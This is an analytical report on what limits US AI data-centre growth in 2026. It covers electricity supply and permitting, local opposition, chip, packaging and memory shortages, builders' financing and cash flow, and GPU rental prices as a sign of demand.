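Permits are harder to speed up with money. In the US, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year generally faces a full review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW plant with good emission controls, running all year, emits about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a plant for a gigawatt site would emit several times the threshold. Even in the fastest states, an air permit can take a year or more. Developers look for places with easier rules. SpaceXAI's Colossus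 2 is in Memphis, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, but its power plant is in Mississippi, which let "temporary" turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit.

Project Jupiter had more trouble getting permits. In November 2025 its developer applied for two separate gas plants and promised to cap each one's emissions just under 250 tons, although one of them could have emitted 521. New Mexico's regulator said it couldn't enforce limits so close to 250 tons, and the public submitted some 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. But in August the state's Supreme Court froze the permit proceedings.

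Fuel cells still need gas, and the pipeline for Jupiter had no approved route when it missed its contractual opening date of 15 August 2026. In June, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues predicted first power in 2029. Three months later, Holbrook and colleagues, at the same firm as Knuhtsen, expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Because even specialists' estimates can change this much in one summer, a single date for any of these projects isn't very reliable.

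Spending has eased shortages of equipment more than other shortages. Makers of large gas turbines have sold out past 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. AI companies have therefore turned to piston engines, which utilities mostly ignore. Twenty-two manufacturers now have large data-centre orders, up from twelve a year ago. INNIO, an engine maker, expects its factories to produce about 10 GW a year by 2030, nearly three times as much as in 2025. On-site power plants still need transformers and switchgear, for which they compete with utilities and the data centres themselves.

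Labour is the next constraint. SemiAnalysis estimates that data centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027, and on-site generators compete with the data centres themselves for electricians. Operators must also keep an on-site plant stable without support from the grid. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it.

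Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to at least double every year for several years. Doubling twice from 3 GW gives 12 GW at the end of 2028. Ontiveros and colleagues put "40GW+" by 2028 in their subtitle, with a question mark. Reaching 40 GW would require capacity to grow about 3.7-fold each year for two years, despite the hurdles above.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no gas and no air permit. Epoch AI cites a proposal to build data centres in the American Southwest with their own solar panels, batteries and a little backup gas. Its proponents say this could supply over 1,000 GW, with each site taking around two years to build. The panels and batteries are easy enough to get, but the sites need a lot of land because panels produce nothing at night and little in winter. Epoch AI divides solar capacity by five to estimate steady supply, so a constant gigawatt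 takes about 5 GW of panels, which cover 150 square kilometres, two and a half times the area of Manhattan.

Electrical protection is a less obvious problem. During a short circuit, a spinning generator produces five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breaker. Batteries and solar panels produce at most about twice their normal current, which might not trip the breaker, so the site needs extra machines to compensate.

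The best working example is a small site in Nevada, which Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, run on 12 MW of solar and used electric-car batteries. With the grid as backup, it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, compared with about 99.93% for the average US grid connection. Some AI companies would accept the difference, since Meta designs many of its AI sites for only 99% availability. But a gigawatt site would need about eighty times as much solar, and more still to cover nights.

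### Using less at the worst moments

A grid must be able to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its power use during those few peak hours can use the idle capacity without requiring a new power station. The industry calls this demand response.

A study reported by Epoch AI estimated that the existing US grid could take about 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, reducing their otherwise constant load whenever supply was tight. That cut is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but the study spread it over about 85 hours, during which the average site would still run at around three-quarters of its normal power. A cut of 1% would make room for 126 GW. That is only 1.7 times as much capacity for four times the cut, because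 the first few hours of cuts help the most.

Giving up 0.25% of a site's computing is a trivial loss compared with opening a year late, and batteries or backup generators could cover much of it. Google has already signed agreements to do this in Indiana and Tennessee. But Epoch AI points out that nobody has tried demand response at anything near 100 GW, and that the study may be too optimistic. PJM proposed that data centres accept cuts in emergencies, and that these become compulsory if too few volunteered. The data centres objected that this would single them out for worse service than existing customers. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to slow it down for now.

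The location of spare capacity also matters. Levitt and Giuffre, in *Navigating the US data center energy demand*, an S&P Global article, found about 70 GW of spare generating capacity across the US even in the hours when supply is tightest. Reliably serving the 85 GW of data centre requests expected by 2030 would take about 100 GW, and demand response could in theory cover the 30 GW shortfall. But much of the spare capacity is in regions where developers aren't building, and moving the power takes the transmission lines that are five to ten years away.

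### Epoch AI's sum

In December 2025 Epoch AI added these sources together and compared the total with an assumed need of 100 GW for American AI by 2030. That assumption was high for the time. A few months earlier, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, had put US AI capacity at 5 GW and projected more than 50 GW by 2030.

For gas, Epoch AI used forecasts of about 100 GW of new American plants by 2030, of which planners would count on about 80 GW at peak. For solar, it assumed 40 GW a year for five years and counted a fifth of the total, or 40 GW. It said it didn't know how much of the new gas would go to AI. The first column below shows Epoch AI's figures. The other two are a rough test of how much can go wrong before the total falls short.

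| Source by 2030 | Epoch AI's estimate | Half the new plants serve other users | And only a quarter of the demand response works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 80 GW | 40 GW | 40 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| Demand response | 76 GW | 76 GW | 19 GW |
| Total | 196 GW | 136 GW | 79 GW |

The sum survives one large disappointment but not two. It is the basis for Epoch AI's view that power adds months, not years.

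A year later, the gas forecast looks wrong. Ontiveros and colleagues expect under 10 GW of new gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027, so reaching 100 GW by 2030 would take more than 26 GW a year from 2028 to 2030. Wood Mackenzie says the US added only 4 GW a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI was counting on the big turbine makers, which sold out. It was right that buyers would pay for less efficient equipment they could get sooner, but the 75 GW of on-site orders went largely to suppliers it hadn't counted.

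The bigger weakness is the assumption of 100 GW. If data-centre additions rise steadily from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, they total about 260 GW. That includes data centres that don't do AI, but the supplies in the table would still not cover it. Epoch AI mentioned forecasts of around 250 GW and was sceptical of them. So "months, not years" applies to 100 GW of building, and companies that want two and a half times as much could run out of power.

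Delays slow the growth rate of capacity only if they keep getting longer. If capacity would otherwise double every year and every site opens six months late, the world has 29% less capacity on any given day than it would have had, but capacity still doubles every year. If instead sites due this year open three months late, next year's six months late, and the following year's nine months late, then sites planned a year apart open fifteen months apart, and capacity grows 74% a year instead of 100%.

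Knuhtsen and colleagues say that waits for electrical equipment have steadied somewhat over the past year. But little new gas generation is due on the grid before 2028, so waits for a grid connection will probably keep getting longer until then, and on-site plants have to supply the missing power.

### Was half of 2026 cancelled?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that about half of the US data centres due to open that year would be delayed or cancelled. The claim spread quickly, for example in Wilkins (2026), *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*. It came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*, on Slashdot, repeated the explanation that transformers, switchgear and batteries were scarce. If true, the claim would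 be strong evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion.

Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed what Sightline had counted. Their satellite pictures showed that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also replied that many of the missing projects had never been likely to open in 2026. One of them, a 5 GW campus in Texas called Data City, had promised 300 MW for that year, but its developer's website had little more than a contact button, and satellite pictures showed no sign of work. Such projects have no equipment on order, so cancelling them doesn't free up transformers or reduce computing capacity.

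SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, so it has a commercial reason to criticise this one. Others do find delays. The satellite-analysis firm SynMax estimated that about 40% of the AI data centre sites due in 2026 could finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* defines a delay as construction lagging behind the date in a company's earnings guidance or in an industry database. Uptime Intelligence has tracked more than 350 data centre proposals of over 100 MW since 2021 and expects half of them to be built, according to its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

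| Who | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Announced US capacity due in 2026 | About half delayed or cancelled |
| SynMax | Sites due in 2026, against official dates | About 40% could be over three months late |
| Marsh | Projects, against plans of one to two years | 50–60% late |
| Uptime Intelligence | All proposals over 100 MW since 2021 | 50% expected to be built |

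Most of these can be true at once. About half of all proposed campuses are never built, which is normal because announcing one costs little, and many of the sites that do get built open some months late. Those delays fit Epoch AI's estimate of "months" quite well for 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that their forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for leased sites by less than 5%. Because these forecasts already allowed for slow utilities and missing equipment, their stability shows that 2026 brought few surprises, but not how much capacity would have opened if power had been easy to get.

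### Neighbours who say no

On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. These votes happen where opponents have already organised, so they don't represent the whole country. A survey that summer by the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a better idea of national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

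By May, legislators and councils had also proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoria, or temporary bans on new building, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. The count is from Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to builders who can't get grid power. Local opposition had already delayed about $64 billion of American projects by early 2025, according to T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network*.

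In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues thought data center moratoria mattered little, because the ones they examined covered places where almost nobody was building. Maine, whose governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Developers who meet resistance usually withdraw quietly and go to the next county, but November's results suggest that fewer counties will be willing to take them.

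Higher electricity bills are a large part of the grievance. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University tried to measure data centres' contribution by studying four American grids. Arshad reports that they found that in 2025 data centres paid only $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth. Everyone else paid the rest, and the burden fell hardest on poorer and rural households. The researchers also estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise adds about 6% to 10% if the utility passes it all on.

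The AI industry could easily afford to pay the difference. By Epoch AI's figures, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, so $5.13 billion is about seven months of one site's costs. But no single company can resolve the problem by paying, because regulators decide how utilities divide the costs of the grid, and a developer that overpaid would still face voters angry about everyone else's data centres. Cheaper bills also wouldn't resolve complaints about noise and water. Companies can buy goodwill by spending early and locally. Microsoft put $31 million into a water-recycling system in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. But that sort of relationship takes years to build, which is a problem for a company that wants to expand quickly.

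Holbrook and colleagues expect Texas to host more on-site generation than any other state because air permits and pipelines are easier to get there. In August, ServerNews reports, Texas suspended new grid connections for data centres, which pushes builders further towards their own power plants. In November, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa as governor, and she has said she would ban new projects until state lawmakers pass rules for the industry. An off-grid plant lets a builder avoid the queue for a grid connection, but it would not exempt the data centre from a ban.

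## Are chips, memory or money scarcer than electricity?

A builder who has waited in the queue for power must also wait for chips to fill the building. Idle chips or buildings are a better guide to which shortage is limiting growth than companies' complaints. Unused chips with nowhere to plug them in suggest a shortage of power, while empty racks in a building with power and cooling suggest a shortage of chips.

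### What stood idle

In the best-known case of idle chips, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. He said he was short of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, so slow construction may have held Microsoft up as much as the grid did.

Fortune (2025) reported in November that two data centres in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia is based, might stand empty for years. The developer of one applied to build it in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware, the city's utility is spending $450 million on upgrades due by 2028 and shares out power among its customers as new lines and substations open.

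The clearest case from 2026 is Amazon's. Internal emails seen by Business Insider showed that in August its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks, and another $3 billion a month after that, through Early Rack Receipt, a scheme that lets it take racks before their destination is ready. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), which relayed the story, some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity to run them, and at least one team had no clear way to get its racks into a data centre. Amazon denied that it lacked a deployment plan and called keeping finished hardware near its destination "best business practice". IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the report doesn't establish that all the racks are idle.

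Five billion dollars is about eight days of Amazon's planned 2026 capital spending. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures, a gigawatt of IT capacity needs about $21 billion of servers, so the August racks would fill roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. Leaving them all uninstalled would cost about $100 million a month.

Zitron (2026), a critic of the AI boom, thinks in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that the number of idle chips is far larger. Infobae reports his estimate that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry could be in storage or without power. At $21 billion a gigawatt, that is 9 to 14 GW of IT capacity, or 13 to 20 GW of whole-site capacity. The power needed by the world's AI chips is growing by about 30 GW in 2026, so his estimate equals five to eight months of worldwide deliveries. Shipping, installing and testing would be enough to explain two or three months' worth,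 but eight months' worth would be a serious blockage. Some of these chips would be idle for reasons other than electricity, since Singh (2026) points out in *What are dark GPUs* that unfinished buildings and badly designed systems also keep chips switched off.

By a simple count, chips waiting for power have clearly been more common than powered halls waiting for chips. Late hardware was only one of several problems at IREN's Texas site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that problems with the design of an earlier Nvidia rack forced the developer to redesign parts of the building at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, in 2024–25. Bad weather and permits also caused delays there. There seem to be no reports from 2026 of a finished, powered hall standing empty for lack of chips.

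The count probably overstates the case for power, because a chip shortage leaves little visible evidence. Chips that were never made don't appear in warehouses, and developers have no reason to finish a hall months before its chips arrive. Scarce chips can even cause racks to end up in storage, since a buyer whose building isn't ready may accept a delivery to avoid losing its place in line. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, describes this pattern as over-ordering and under-building, and warns that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

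On the other hand, the servers for a site cost about twice as much as the building, so a company with a choice would rather have an empty building than idle chips. Amazon ended up with idle chips, which suggests that power at those sites really was late.

### Wafers, packages and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, prints circuits on silicon wafers. It then uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip.

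Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in March, in another SemiAnalysis article, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, that the supply of silicon was stopping the big cloud companies from spending even more. All the main families of AI chip are moving in 2026 to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which until then made mostly phone and computer chips. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and TSMC to run these lines above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. More lines need more clean rooms, which take years to build, so they think TSMC won't be able to fully meet demand for two years.

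The delay has the same cause as the delay in power stations. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's spending on new plant passed its previous peak only in 2025. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would add capacity to a process that had already reached its target, which it does not normally do, according to UDN's *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*. One new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

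TSMC also has reasons not to rush to add capacity. It keeps about 66 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips, so it already profits well from the shortage, and it would be left with empty factories if the boom ended. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

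TSMC could make slightly more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if it moved a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. That is about 3% of the 26 million high-end AI chips that the research firm DIGITIMES expects the world to ship in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The extra GPUs would also need memory and packaging.

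In March, Chiam and colleagues described chip packaging as tight but easing. By October, however, TSMC was considering raising its price for CoWoS packaging by as much as 20%, and the wait for packaging and other chipmaking equipment, previously three to six months, had grown to as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC hadn't confirmed the price rise, but it had stopped haggling with its equipment suppliers, apparently because it cared more about getting the machines on time than about their price. Newer chips also take longer to test, which ties up the machines. Customers who want advanced wafers beyond their TSMC allotment could pay up to 25% extra in 2027.

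Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity vary. Tom's Hardware reports figures from the research firm TrendForce, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) reports others from Taiwan's China Times.

| CoWoS wafers a month | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 106,000 | 227,000 | 114% |
| China Times | 130,000 | 200,000 | 54% |

*TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that in May TSMC described growth of more than 80% a year through 2027 in its advanced packaging capacity. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027. If both rows of the table show year-end capacity, and capacity grows evenly between year-ends, each gives an average of about 165,000 for 2027. That would be about 8% less than demand, not counting rival packaging firms, which DIGITIMES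 expects to take on much more of this work.

The most striking price rises have been in memory. Prices for ordinary memory chips (DRAM) rose by more than 60% in a single quarter at Micron, and contract prices for the solid-state drives that data centres use rose 80% in one quarter, according to Tom Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes the shortage worse because it uses about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary memory, and the next generation will use nearly four times as much.

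Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave higher memory prices as the main reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. The extra $20 billion would pay for a year's electricity at 34 sites of the size Epoch AI priced. In October Jassy said that power and memory were both in short supply and that he didn't expect the memory shortage to end in 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon AWS cloud capacity sold out through 2027* (2026).

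High prices ration memory, though they mostly fail to ration grid power. When phones and laptops get more expensive, people buy fewer of them, and memory makers sell the memory to data centres instead. But this works slowly. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM, and they think the makers have already planned for a fall of 10–15%. Ordinary memory has also become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, so AI companies will probably have to offer more for HBM in the next round of contracts before the makers switch production to it.

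### Does silicon bind through 2027?

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in March that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", and expected no full relief for two years. *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, instead identifies energy as the binding constraint in 2026 and 2027, replacing computing. SemiAnalysis's own energy analysts lend some support to that view, since they expect the American grid to run out of spare capacity by 2027.

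If annual additions of American data-centre capacity rise evenly to SemiAnalysis's figure for 2030, about 37 GW will be added in 2027, 75% more than in 2026. That growth is well within the range of forecasts for TSMC's packaging, so neither power nor packaging is obviously growing more slowly. Which is scarcer in 2027 would then depend on which was scarcer at the end of 2026, when some chips were already waiting for power.

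A rougher calculation makes power look scarcer. Nvidia's current 72-GPU rack needs up to 142 kW, or about 2 kW per GPU. If all of DIGITIMES's 26 million chips drew that much, they would need 51 GW of IT capacity, or about 72 GW for whole sites. Many will be smaller chips from Google or Amazon, so suppose the average chip needs half as much power, which brings the total for whole sites to 36 GW. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies only about 22 GW of new AI data centres a year. Either the chip forecast is too high, the IEA's forecast is too low, or many of the chips will not be installed in 2027.

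Silicon supply looks like the tighter limit in early 2026, but the claim that it will remain so through 2027 is too confident. The case for this had weakened by October, and the limit in 2027 could be either silicon or electricity. Memory is the best reason to think silicon might still be the limit, because a memory shortage would reduce the number of chips that need power.

Whether the stockpile of chips grows faster than deliveries matters more than its size. If warehouses hold two months of deliveries this year and two months next year, chip production limits growth, and power only delays installation a little. If the stockpile rises from two months of deliveries to four and then six, power limits growth.

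### China has the power

China is in nearly the opposite position from the United States. It has ample electricity, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips. If electricity were the only constraint, China would be far ahead in AI computing. Instead, Chinese companies such as Huawei use extra electricity to make up for weaker chips.

China has also had idle data centres with both power and chips, which fit neither half of the test. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that local governments and investors had rushed to build AI data centres after ChatGPT appeared, and that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused, by Chinese media's estimates. Many of the sites were in remote provinces with cheap power, too far from users to respond quickly. The rent for a server with eight H100 chips had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan a month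 to 75,000. These sites lacked customers, or at least customers who wanted what they offered.

That had changed by autumn 2026, when Chinese rents for Nvidia chips were rising. This might mean that Chinese companies had found much more use for the chips, or that export controls had made the chips scarcer. We can't tell which from rents alone.

The Chinese case shows that plentiful power doesn't produce much AI computing without enough chips. It doesn't show that power is unimportant in the United States, where companies are free to buy any chips they can get but have to wait for grid power. It is also a reason for caution about treating idle data centers as evidence of a computing glut, since a badly placed site can stand empty while well-placed computing is scarce, and a glut can become a shortage two years later.

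### Running short of cash

Money is the other input that everything needs. Free cash flow, the usual measure of how much a company has left, is the cash from its business minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In 2026 it turned negative at three of the four largest builders.

| Company | Free cash flow | Period | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1bn | Third quarter of 2026 | $195–205bn |
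| Meta | −$2.1bn | Third quarter of 2026 | $135–145bn |
| Amazon | −$42.4bn | Twelve months to September 2026 | About $220bn |
| Microsoft | Positive | Third quarter of 2026 | $170bn |

Alphabet burned cash in the previous quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, with an outflow of $5.9 billion, according to Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Meta took in $32.8 billion from its business and spent $34.9 billion on capital projects (Meta, 2026). Amazon's figure covers a whole year, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Its outflow over the twelve months to June was only $7.6 billion, so the annual figure in IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets* (2026) implies that the third quarter was about $35 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. Infobae reports that an AWS executive told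 his staff he expected the AI business to stay deeply cash-negative for another couple of years.

A company can have negative cash flow without lacking customers. Epoch AI's method implies that a one-gigawatt site costs $31 billion up front for servers and buildings, before network gear. If the site then brought in $14 billion a year, the rate at which Microsoft rents capacity to OpenAI, and cost $1.5 billion a year to run, it would pay for itself in about two and a half years. But if the company doubled its building every year, and each site began earning the year after it was built, the company would still spend more than it took in every year.

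| Year | Builds | Spends | Earns from earlier sites | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GW | $31bn | – | −$31bn |
| 2 | 2 GW | $62bn | $12.5bn | −$49.5bn |
| 3 | 4 GW | $124bn | $37.5bn | −$86.5bn |

After three years the company has spent $167 billion more than it has taken in, even though every chip is rented and every site is profitable. If it stopped building, it would take in $87.5 billion in the fourth year. If it keeps building, it has to raise money from outside, and faster growth requires more of it.

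Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Meta said in October that it planned to raise up to $95 billion in equity. It had about $82 billion in cash and $81 billion in long-term debt, and had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Nvidia and two other chipmakers expressed interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of the shares, which would make them depend on Meta as both a customer and an investment.

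### How doubt reaches the building site

Even builders who can absorb a higher electricity bill have to consider the opportunity cost of capital, which is the return investors could earn elsewhere. Epoch AI's yearly payments for servers and buildings imply a return of about 6.4% if servers last five years and buildings eleven. If investors wanted 11.4% instead, a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost about $1 billion more a year, while doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion.

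Jassy said in October that Amazon "could invest a lot more and it wouldn't be a bad use of capital", given that it had already sold its capacity for 2026 (CNA, *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, 2026). Chips also have competing uses. In July Microsoft was giving its own Copilot assistant priority over customers of its Azure cloud (Stanciuc, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, 2026), so the opportunity cost of using chips for Copilot included the rent those customers would have paid.

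A lender who pays for a site in 2026 gets most of the money back in 2028 or later. If the lender doubts there will be enough customers by then, it charges more interest or refuses the loan, even though every existing chip is busy. Doubts about future demand can therefore stop construction in 2026, which looks like a shortage of money.

Chip rents help distinguish a financing squeeze from a lack of customers. In a financing squeeze, fewer chips get installed, so rents for those already running hold or rise. A lack of customers pushes rents down and leaves chips idle. If unfounded doubts about demand caused the squeeze, investors could see their mistake within a year or two as rents rose. If the doubts were right, rents would fall even with fewer chips installed.

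Investors had doubts in the autumn of 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that TSMC's shares hit a record on 5 October and Nvidia's on 6 October, and that Nvidia's then fell by about 11% within the month. Alphabet's results sent its shares down about 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October, even though its cloud sales had more than doubled. Investors were worried partly about advertising, but one investor, Jeremy Saltsburg of Check Capital, told Cai and Sriram that capital spending of $300 billion in 2027 "could potentially scare the market" now that free cash flow was negative.

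On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the day's falls to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Unlike the other two, the last worry is about building too little. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St., and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

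Share prices matter most to companies that are about to sell shares. If Meta's share price fell by a quarter, it would have to sell a third more shares to raise the same sum. Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion of its $95 billion gradually on the open market, starting only after a new class of shares begins trading in early 2027. It hasn't fixed the timing or terms, and has told investors that it might not go ahead.

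Even so, the largest builders weren't short of money in 2026. Alphabet told analysts in late October that it would spend significantly more in 2027, and Meta had just raised the bottom of its spending range for 2026. Amazon kept to its $220 billion plan. Microsoft cut its forecast because suppliers delivered late. Money was short in 2026 for small developers who needed $5 billion for a power plant before they had a tenant. For the largest builders, a shortage of money is a risk for 2027. It could arrive much faster than the other shortages, since a power shortage takes years to develop and investors can change their minds within a day.

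## Does demand for AI computing exceed the supply?

Lenders who doubt that there will be customers in 2028 can at least check whether customers wanted the chips that existed in 2026. Rental prices for old chips are a useful indicator, because they should fall as the chips age unless demand is strong.

### Why rents for old chips usually fall

Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times as much work as an old one. Nobody who can get the new chip will pay more than $2 an hour for the old one, because three old chips at that price do the same work for the same money. So the rent for a chip should drop when a better one arrives, and until late 2025 most people in the industry expected this to happen to Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. If the old chip rents for $3 instead, demand for the new one at $6 must exceed supply, and buyers who couldn't get it have bid up the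 rent for the old one.

Other things can raise chip rents too. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), memory became so expensive early in the year that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. Chips already running then earned more because fewer new ones came online. Renters also kept the chips they had.

Old chips can also become useful for new kinds of work. Ornn, a company that publishes indices of chip rents, calculated in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that producing a million tokens with one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, costs $0.12 in rent on Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chip and $0.27 on the newer H100. The rent for an A100 could therefore rise because that kind of model became popular, even if newer chips were easy to get.

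Rents rise whether supply shrinks or demand grows, but the number of chips on hire falls in the first case and rises in the second. Between March and September 2026, the A100's rent rose 20%, the number of A100s on offer rose 13%, and the share of them on hire rose from 74% to 90%. About 37% more A100s were therefore on hire, which points to growing demand. However, Ornn counts only chips that providers offer on demand, so some of the increase may be A100s that came off long contracts elsewhere.

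### What rents did in 2026

Ornn's rental prices for the H100 and the newer B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, then recovered from the spring onward. The H100's price was steady until early May and rose after that. The price of the H200, released between the two, jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and was rising again in October.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's figures in a blog post on 23 October, and press accounts of the post disagree. Asianet Newsable reports the H200 up 160% and the H100 up 35%. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports the H200 up 143% and the H100 up 54%. Both count from the start of January, so a different starting date can't explain the gap.

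iXBT's article probably mistook a different comparison in the same post for the rise since January. a16z also compared each rent with a straight-line depreciation path, on which a chip loses a sixth of its original value every year, and found rents 9% to 143% above it. iXBT's figures span the same range, from 9% for the A100 to 143% for the H200.

| Chip | Rise since January | Height above the depreciation path (probably) |
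|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation chip) | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |

The B200 figures are still inconsistent. Tunguz reported in April that the chip's rent on Ornn's index had risen from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, with jumps around the release of new models. If $2.31 was 23% below the January rent, the January rent was about $3, and the $8.77 that Ornn recorded on 20 October was a rise of about 190%. Ornn may have revised the series since, or the articles may quote different versions of it. The figures support only the claim that the B200's rent on Ornn's index more than doubled.

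Other series agree on the direction for the H100 and disagree on almost everything else.

| What it measures for an H100 | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Silicon Data's rental series | Just under $2 (January) | Nearly $3 (August) | About +50% |
| Ornn's index | About $2.50 (January) | About $3.30 (October) | +35% |
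| Completed rentals from neoclouds | $2.62 (mid-September) | $2.74 (mid-October) | +4.6% |
| Amazon's price for reserved blocks | $5.19 (August) | $5.97 (October) | +15% |

The first row is from SemiAnalysis's survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers. The second is from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), another iXBT article, in which the B200's price rose only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, far less than on Ornn's index. The fourth is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week. The fifth is from Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026).

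Price levels differ this much because H100 hours are sold on different terms, from reserved blocks with a guarantee at Amazon to leftover capacity without one at small providers. Only the changes within a single price series are very useful.

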